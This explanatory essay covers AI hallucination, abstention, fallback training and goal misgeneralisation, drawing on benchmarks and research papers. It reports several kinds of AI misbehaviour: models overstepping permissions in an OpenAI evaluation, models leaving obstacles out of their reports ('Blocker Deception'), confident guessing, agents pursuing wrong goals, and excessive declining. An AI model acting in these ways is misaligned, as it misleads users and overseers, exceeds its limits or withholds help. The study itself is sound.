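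If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined questions, the three main measures are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model gets right.

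A model can lead on accuracy and still guess most of the time when it doesn't know the answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model got 672 right. Of the other 328, it got 238 (72.6%) wrong, declined 66 and got 24 partly right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67.2 − 23.8 = 43.4.

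Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered about 220 of every 1,000 questions incorrectly. The newer model gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so the net score stayed the same.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new set, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

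Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Even if they knew none of the answers, they would get only about 4% of questions wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's error rate. However, their accuracy is lower than Fable 5.2's. They can't have got much more than 65% of questions right, because with so few errors that would give them one of the three highest net scores, and all three belong to Fable 5.2 at different levels of reasoning effort.

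Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer. But the first section counted a fallback as one unit of trouble and an error as ten. If partly right answers count as fallbacks, Fable 5.2 causes about 9 + 10 × 12 = 129 units per 100 questions, more than the 100 units from having no model. If Gemini 4 Carbon gets half the questions right, it gets 2% wrong and causes 48 + 10 × 2 = 68 units.

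OpenAI's models have also become more willing to decline. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 51% on the older questions, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The change at Google is even larger. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score, 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. The question sets differ, but Google's fall from 88% to 4% in about a year is too large to come from added knowledge alone. The earlier models' guessing must have depended heavily on how their developers trained them.

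When a safety filter flags a request to one of the Fable models, an older Claude model answers instead, which complicates the Claude scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions put to Fable 5. The fallback responds to possible misuse, so it doesn't help with a harmless question that is too hard.

### Why training and tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute language models' guessing to the incentives the models face. In one example, they asked a model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

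Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday. They prove that if one in five of the people whose birthdays appear in the text have them mentioned only once, a pretrained model will, under certain conditions, get at least about one in five birthdays wrong. The main condition is that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the text it learned from. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it predicts ordinary text badly.

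Developers could later train models not to guess, but most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers and 0 if it declines. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore raises the expected score.

Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses on the 40 questions it can't answer, and the other declines to answer them.

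| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

Ranking models by accuracy places a model that guesses above one that declines to answer. If developers keep whichever version scores higher, they will select for guessing, even if they don't intend to.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when

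*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule again, with points in place of costs. AA-Omniscience's net score has a penalty of 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model could follow that rule perfectly and still be wrong on many of the questions it answers.

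The incentive account fits the fall in abstention in Tülu 3, where the last stage of training rewarded checkable answers. It also helps explain why instructions alone have limited effect. Jackson and colleagues told every model that declining was better than being wrong, yet GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Instructions worked better in AbstentionBench, where Kirichenko and colleagues used a prompt describing the situations in which a model should abstain. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention.

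A penalty can only work if something in the model differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't.

### What unfamiliar examples teach

Experiments on fine-tuning show that models pick up the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. *Fine-tuning* follows pretraining and uses a smaller set of examples to teach a model how to respond to questions. Some of these examples contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that these unfamiliar examples largely determine how the model later answers other unfamiliar questions.

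Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the life of an obscure postmaster with a target answer that gives a birthplace, a school and several dates. The model has no stored facts that help predict these details, but it can still reduce its training loss by giving a plausible birthplace, school and dates. The best such response is a blind guess, like the constant guess that image classifiers drift towards, except that it minimises the loss over only the unfamiliar examples instead of the whole training set.

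Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was by asking the model 12 times before fine-tuning and counting the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned three copies:

- The first copy saw the true answer to every question. On unfamiliar new questions, it gave more and more wrong answers.
- The second copy saw "I don't know" in place of the answer to each unfamiliar question. On unfamiliar new questions, it increasingly said "I don't know".
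- The third copy saw "I don't know" equally often, but on questions chosen at random. It declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

The third copy shows that examples of declining have to be paired with questions that this particular model can't answer. Examples prepared for one model could therefore teach a more knowledgeable one to decline questions it would get right.

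A multiple-choice test gives more direct evidence of the blind guess. In one version, the right answers to the familiar examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to the unfamiliar examples were always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% each for B and C.

Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then has an expected score of

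0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75.

The model increasingly declined unfamiliar questions when declining carried no penalty, but increasingly guessed when declining also carried a 3-point penalty, which made guessing the better option.

This method is harder to apply to long answers, because a person or program has to judge many separate claims. Developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to judge them. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also make blind guesses about unfamiliar examples. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data are true, it tends to rate unfamiliar falsehoods as true, and the language model learns to produce more of them. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates, so the researchers trained reward models that avoid giving high scores on unfamiliar subjects. Language models trained with these wrote more accurate biographies and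 plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models.

### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produces its refusals. They broke its internal signals down into *features*, patterns of activity that tend to go with a recognisable idea, and traced how the features affect each other.

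When the model receives a question, features linked to being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a second group of features linked to known people and known answers. This group suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model answers the question. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the second group, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model says it doesn't know who that is.

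To test whether these features cause the behaviour, the researchers turned on the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered that he was a chess player.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model had no reliable memory of his papers.

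If other models work in the same way, they should most reliably decline questions about subjects they have never encountered, and make more false claims about obscure details of familiar ones. Many AA-Omniscience questions are about such details, for example those of a widely used programming language. This may be one reason hallucination rates on it have been so high, but a few prompts to one small model are too little evidence to conclude this.

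### Signs of an unsolvable problem

A model may also produce evidence that a problem has no solution and then answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the written reasoning of the models they tested often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small reasoning models on competition maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Otherwise, they either invented what was missing, such as a handling charge in a question about shopping, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

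Liu and colleagues then looked for signs of the flaw inside the models. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal signals, on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. By the end of the models' reasoning, the probes usually classified more than 80% of new problems correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that would otherwise have run to the length limit, the model then correctly declined.

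The evidence does not fully support the title's claim that these models err "knowingly". A probe trained on labelled problems may detect odd wording left by the deletions, and the model may not use that signal. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

Liu and colleagues offer a better argument that the signal is useful. They used the probe to monitor the model's reasoning and prompted the model towards abstaining when the probe indicated an unsolvable problem.

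| Model | Unsolvable problems declined: before / after | Solvable problems right: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% / 61% | 62% / 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% / 74% | 70% / 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% / 74% | 70% / 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% / 75% | 61% / 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% / 78% | 67% / 65% |

After the change, 84–88% of abstentions included a correct explanation of the flaw, so the models were not just declining more of everything. However, the probe was trained on the same kind of altered problems. On a second set of simpler word problems, abstention also rose for every model, but by less, from 31–82% across the models to 55–93%.

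### The cost of declining too often

If a dog's owner asked for a dose without giving the dog's weight, a bare "I don't know" would be a poor reply. A model could instead explain that the dose in milligrams is five times the dog's weight in kilograms, or ask for the weight. AbstentionBench counts all three replies as abstentions, so its scores don't distinguish helpful abstentions from useless ones.

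A model that rarely helps can likewise have a low hallucination rate. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Net score is harder to game, but a model that declines every question still gets 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% of answers right and a hallucination rate of 26%, had a net score of about −6, better than GPT-5's −10. But GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right, so someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer it.

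Training a model to decline can also damage the abilities the model is supposed to assess. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained six small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. To get the training labels, they had each model try every problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

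The simplest method, fine-tuning a model to output only the label "solve" or "delegate", severely damaged most of the models. On average they kept 34% of their original problem-solving performance in maths and 20% in science. A damaged model can still appear to judge its own abilities accurately, since it is right to delegate problems it can no longer solve. Yang and colleagues therefore retested every model's abilities after training.

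Adding a written explanation before each label preserved between 83% and 91% of performance on average, but the decisions about which questions to answer were still weak. One model trained this way chose to attempt 82.4% of maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, compared with the 81.8% that would have been correct if it had attempted every problem.

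Reinforcement learning, which let the models write their own explanations and rewarded only the final decision, worked better. The models performed about as well as they had before training, and the model in the example made the correct decision 87.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a separate probe to make the decision, which can't harm the model's abilities but was less accurate. On maths, the probe scored about 0.70 and reinforcement learning about 0.84 on a measure that gives equal weight to "solve" and "delegate" decisions, where 1 is perfect.

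## Can agents be trained to stop or ask for help when out of their depth?

Yang and colleagues' models decided only once, before starting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it on. An agent has to keep making this choice as it works. It also has to learn how to stop, because the right way to do so changes during the task. For example, an agent halfway through a database update may have to undo its changes before handing the job to a person.

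Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned more reward. If an agent is rewarded only for repairing a database, attempting a repair with even a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward than safely restoring the backup, just as guessing raises the expected score on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

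Arora and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1 for success, *c* for fallback and 0 for error, where *c* is between 0 and 1. Trying then has a higher expected reward than falling back only if the chance of success is above *c*, which is Chow's rule again.

### Why a reward for falling back can backfire

An agent that is still learning may apply this rule too early. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the agent currently succeeds in 20% of its attempts. Falling back earns 0.4 and trying earns 0.2 on average, so training steers the agent towards falling back. This is the better choice at its current skill level, but the agent won't improve if it stops trying.

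Arora and colleagues observed this in SafeMaze, a game in which a small network has 50 steps to get through a maze. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. A clear passage leads from the start to a safe square, which counts as a fallback. With *c* at 0.4, networks trained with either of two standard methods, GRPO and RLOO, went to the safe square every time. With RLOO and *c* at 0.1, the network stopped using the fallback. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, the network still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. Every value they tested from 0.3 upwards led to collapse.

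Once an agent almost always falls back, ordinary training can barely change it. In a simple agent with one adjustable score for each outcome, training changes an outcome's score in proportion to

*p* · (*r* − average reward),

where *p* is the outcome's probability and *r* its reward. Suppose the agent falls back 98% of the time and succeeds and errs 1% of the time each. With *c* at 0.4, the average reward is 0.402, so the push towards success is 0.01 × 0.598, or about 0.006. If the three outcomes were equally likely, it would be about 0.18.

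Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each task:

(1 − *c*) log *S* + *c* log(1 − *E*),

where *S* and *E* are the agent's success and error rates on that task. As *S* approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the push towards success stays strong. In the example it is about 0.59, roughly 100 times stronger than before.

The method estimates these rates from a batch of attempts at the same task and gives rare successes more weight. The table shows an invented batch of 32 attempts with *c* at 0.4. The last two columns give the total push for each outcome, after subtracting the batch average from every attempt.

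| Outcome | Attempts | Ordinary training | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2 | +1.6 | +0.60 |
| Fallback | 10 | +2.1 | +0.02 |
| Error | 20 | −3.8 | −0.63 |

Ordinary training favours fallback over success here because there are five times as many fallbacks as successes. GracefulRL gives almost all of its positive reinforcement to the two successes, but it can't do this when a batch contains none. In the maze with *c* at 0.8, training still collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per batch, and only batches of 64 preserved some success.

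The new objective also differs from Chow's rule, under which an agent should never try a task when its probability of success, *q*, is below *c*. The logarithmic objective is highest when the agent tries such a task a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. If *q* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.8, that is 22% of the time. These attempts keep the agent practising on hard tasks, but most of them end in errors.

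### Mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each problem came with one of five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" (*c* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*c* = 0.8). A user can therefore choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it.

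On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the larger model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time with the boldest instruction and 8.9% with the most cautious one. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so most of the errors became fallbacks, as graceful degradation requires.

The cautious model is still unreliable when it answers. With the boldest instruction it can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems, so with the most cautious one it solved at most 17.8%. At least a third of its answers were wrong, whereas an agent that followed Chow's rule with *c* at 0.8 would get at most a fifth wrong. The logarithmic objective encourages extra attempts, which may partly explain the gap. If an error does more than three times as much harm as a fallback, an operator would do better to send every AIME problem to the fallback.

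The model's written reasoning sometimes contains a good reason to stop. In a problem about marbles in an urn, the model derived that two whole numbers multiply to 5/3, identified this as impossible, and answered "I don't know". A model trained only on success tended to answer with a guess at such points.

Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence, then set a threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with calibration rewards, in a method called RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence of *q*, its reward is

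*y* − (*y* − *q*)².

A wrong answer earns −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10%. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR made models much better calibrated, both on the kinds of question used in training and on other kinds, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

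In Arora and colleagues' comparison, GracefulRL succeeded more often than RLCR at the same error rate, with both models. Part of the difference may come from how RLCR training went in these runs. The larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked early and then fell while its calibration kept improving. On the training problems, the smaller model stated only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, which leaves few useful thresholds. RLCR still has the advantage of letting an operator choose the threshold after training.

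A single confidence score is less useful when each action changes the situation. Arora and colleagues therefore also trained a language model to play Minesweeper on a board of 36 squares, six of them mines. A game counts as a success if the model uncovers every safe square within the turn limit, an error if it hits a mine or makes an invalid move, and a fallback if it runs out of turns first. They trained the model with eight turns per game, then tested it on 500 new boards with twelve turns each.

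| Training method | *c* | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only success rewarded | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary training (RLOO) | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With *c* at 0.5, the model made fewer errors and won more games. The model trained only on success made most of its errors late in the game, when time was running out and a risky move was its last chance of a reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid mines reaches safer positions, from which it is easier to finish. The improvement is too large to be explained by which 500 boards were used, but each setting had only one training run, so some of it may be luck.

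### How far does the caution transfer?

Arora and colleagues tested the larger mathematics model on questions from AbstentionBench, which also covers subjects such as medicine, history and ethics. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a model declines most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones. The model's score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590.

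The instruction to be careful therefore has some effect outside mathematics, but 0.677 is not far above what a model would score by declining every question. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so that model would score about 0.62 on the whole set. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Arora and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 separate datasets. The test also penalises a model for declining an answerable question that is too hard for it, although GracefulRL trains the model to do this.

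Adding turns to Minesweeper is a smaller change than giving an agent an unfamiliar job, since the rules and the fallback stay the same. An unfamiliar job may need a fallback that the agent has never practised. For example, learning to write "I don't know" does not teach a model to restore a database. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, and they note that a suitable fallback can be difficult to define.

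In one evaluation, OpenAI gives much stronger models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond what they have permission to do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

An agent that stops should also explain what stopped it. Suppose a missing file prevents an agent from checking one of ten accounts. If the agent reports this, a person can check the account. If it delivers the other nine without comment, the user may assume that all ten are in order. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), in two tests these models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System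 Card* (2026) discusses the problem under "Blocker Deception".

Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The models can therefore often report an obstacle when told to, but operators can't assume they will without such instructions.

### When the skill survives but the goal doesn't

All these methods rely on the agent doing badly, or at least appearing unsure, when it is out of its depth. But an agent can also stay skilful in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a delivery robot has trained only at houses with a letterbox in the front door. At a house with its letterbox by the gate, the robot may walk past the letterbox, climb the steps without stumbling and leave the post on the doormat.

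In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and avoids monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

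This is *goal misgeneralisation*. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. To find out more precisely what it had learned, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless.

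An agent's confidence gives no warning of this. Its confidence in an action measures how clearly it prefers that action to the others, and the CoinRun agent has no reason to prefer another action to going right. The agent's training also produced a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The estimate therefore could not have signalled a problem when the agent ran past the coin.

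Even a perfect measure of skill would not show whether an agent is pursuing the right goal. Langosco and colleagues tested a formula that uses an agent's movements to estimate the probability that it is pursuing some goal. On a simple grid, the formula gave 0.9999 both when the agent went to the right place and when it went to the wrong one, and 0.07 when it wandered about.

More varied training can prevent the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But the maze agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. In both cases, the designer has to know which two goals training has failed to separate.

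An agent can also keep learning after conditions change. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to go for the coin by training further on levels where the coin was in a different place, without any reward information from those levels. This is an active method in Dymond's sense, so the agent still needs a safe way to behave until it has learned from the new levels.

### Asking a mentor

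In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried a method similar to learning to defer in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and gave it a mentor, a second agent trained on randomly placed coins. At each step, the first agent could choose its own action or let the mentor choose for it.

They first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its next action. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including the highest probability it gave to any action and how widely it spread probability across actions. All five improved its results over 1,000 levels, even when it asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it came to a coin in the middle of a level.

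Detectors of unusual images did better, particularly one that used the agent's internal signals. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the best detector, and significantly better than the five measures of uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because some come early, while the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much better a request rule could be, they trained two rules on levels with misplaced coins, which a real designer would not have. Both did far better than asking at random. The first rule, which used the game's images, asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when one wasn't. The second, which used the agent's internal signals, asked 6.1% of the time when a coin was visible and 13.4% when one wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

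Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal signals don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could succeed by going right, so it didn't need to recognise the coin. A monitor that uses only these signals therefore can't detect the coin. It needs its own input from the environment, as the image-based rule had, and some way to learn that coins matter.

### Guarantees for agents that ask

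A random request for help in CoinRun does little harm, and the agent can play again if it fails. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these chances. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

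The agent can't learn by trial and error, so it has to apply the mentor's advice about one input to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*. If *x* and *x*′ are two inputs, then taking the mentor's action for *x*′ when the input is *x* lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

*L* · (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a constant.

Even with this assumption, safety cannot be guaranteed in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a shrinking share of its inputs, in the worst case catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough run, even if the mentor would always have avoided it.

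The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It then has no advice about at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. In this construction, a wrong guess has on average only a 0.0025% chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is less than one in 50,000.

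The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it picks a rule according to these weights. It asks the mentor at random moments and whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action that rule proposes. The random questions limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

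Both can approach their limits very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each input, then over *T* steps the number of questions grows roughly like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), and the extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing each input | Share of steps with a question | Extra risk of catastrophe |
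|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

These are upper limits, and an agent may do better in practice. But a camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem guarantees little for a robot unless a few numbers can summarise what matters in the image.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also collect rewards. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the paper's agent earns an average reward that approaches the mentor's, and the agent again asks for help less and less often.

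The assumption of local generalisation can fail in CoinRun. If the agent's internal signals don't represent the coin, a level with a coin in the middle can look identical to one without. The distance between the two levels is then zero, so the agent doesn't ask the mentor for help, even though the mentor would act differently in each. The theorem requires only that some description of the inputs satisfies the assumption, but the agent has to measure distance in a description that includes the coin.

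The mentor also has to be safe and available. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. In their model the mentor answers at once, unlike Waymo's remote assistants during the blackout.

### Inconsistent failures and wrong goals

The CoinRun agent makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether language models fail in this steady way, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or inconsistently. They run a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

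error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between runs. *Incoherence* here means variance divided by error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its failures have no pattern.

For coding tasks, they check which tests a model's program passes in each run. Suppose the program passes one test in 60% of runs. The average result is 0.4 short of a perfect 1, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the incoherence is 0.24/(0.16 + 0.24) = 0.6. If the program failed the test in every run, the incoherence would be 0.

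Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now old models, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

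Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect capable AI systems' failures on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

GPT-5 in METR's tests and GPT-6.2 Astra in *Humanity's First Exam* failed more consistently, though on different tasks. By the same measure, GPT-5's incoherence on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours would be only about 0.17 if it succeeded half the time on each METR task where its results were mixed. The questions given to Astra were easy for people, so its consistency fits the finding that larger models are less incoherent on easy questions. The prediction about hard tasks still needs to be tested on current models.

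Incoherence is also an imperfect guide to an agent's goals. A model may give the same wrong answer 30 times because it learned a false fact, without pursuing any goal. An agent with a steady wrong goal may also produce varied results, as a CoinRun agent would if it always headed right but ran into a different monster each time. Hägele and colleagues can measure bias only where they know the right result, which excludes many of the open-ended situations where a wrong goal would matter most.

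The distinction helps an operator choose a check. Repeating a task and comparing the results can expose incoherent failures, as long as the agent works on a copy where its actions have no lasting effect. Repetition would not have exposed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, which an operator could find only by moving the coin.
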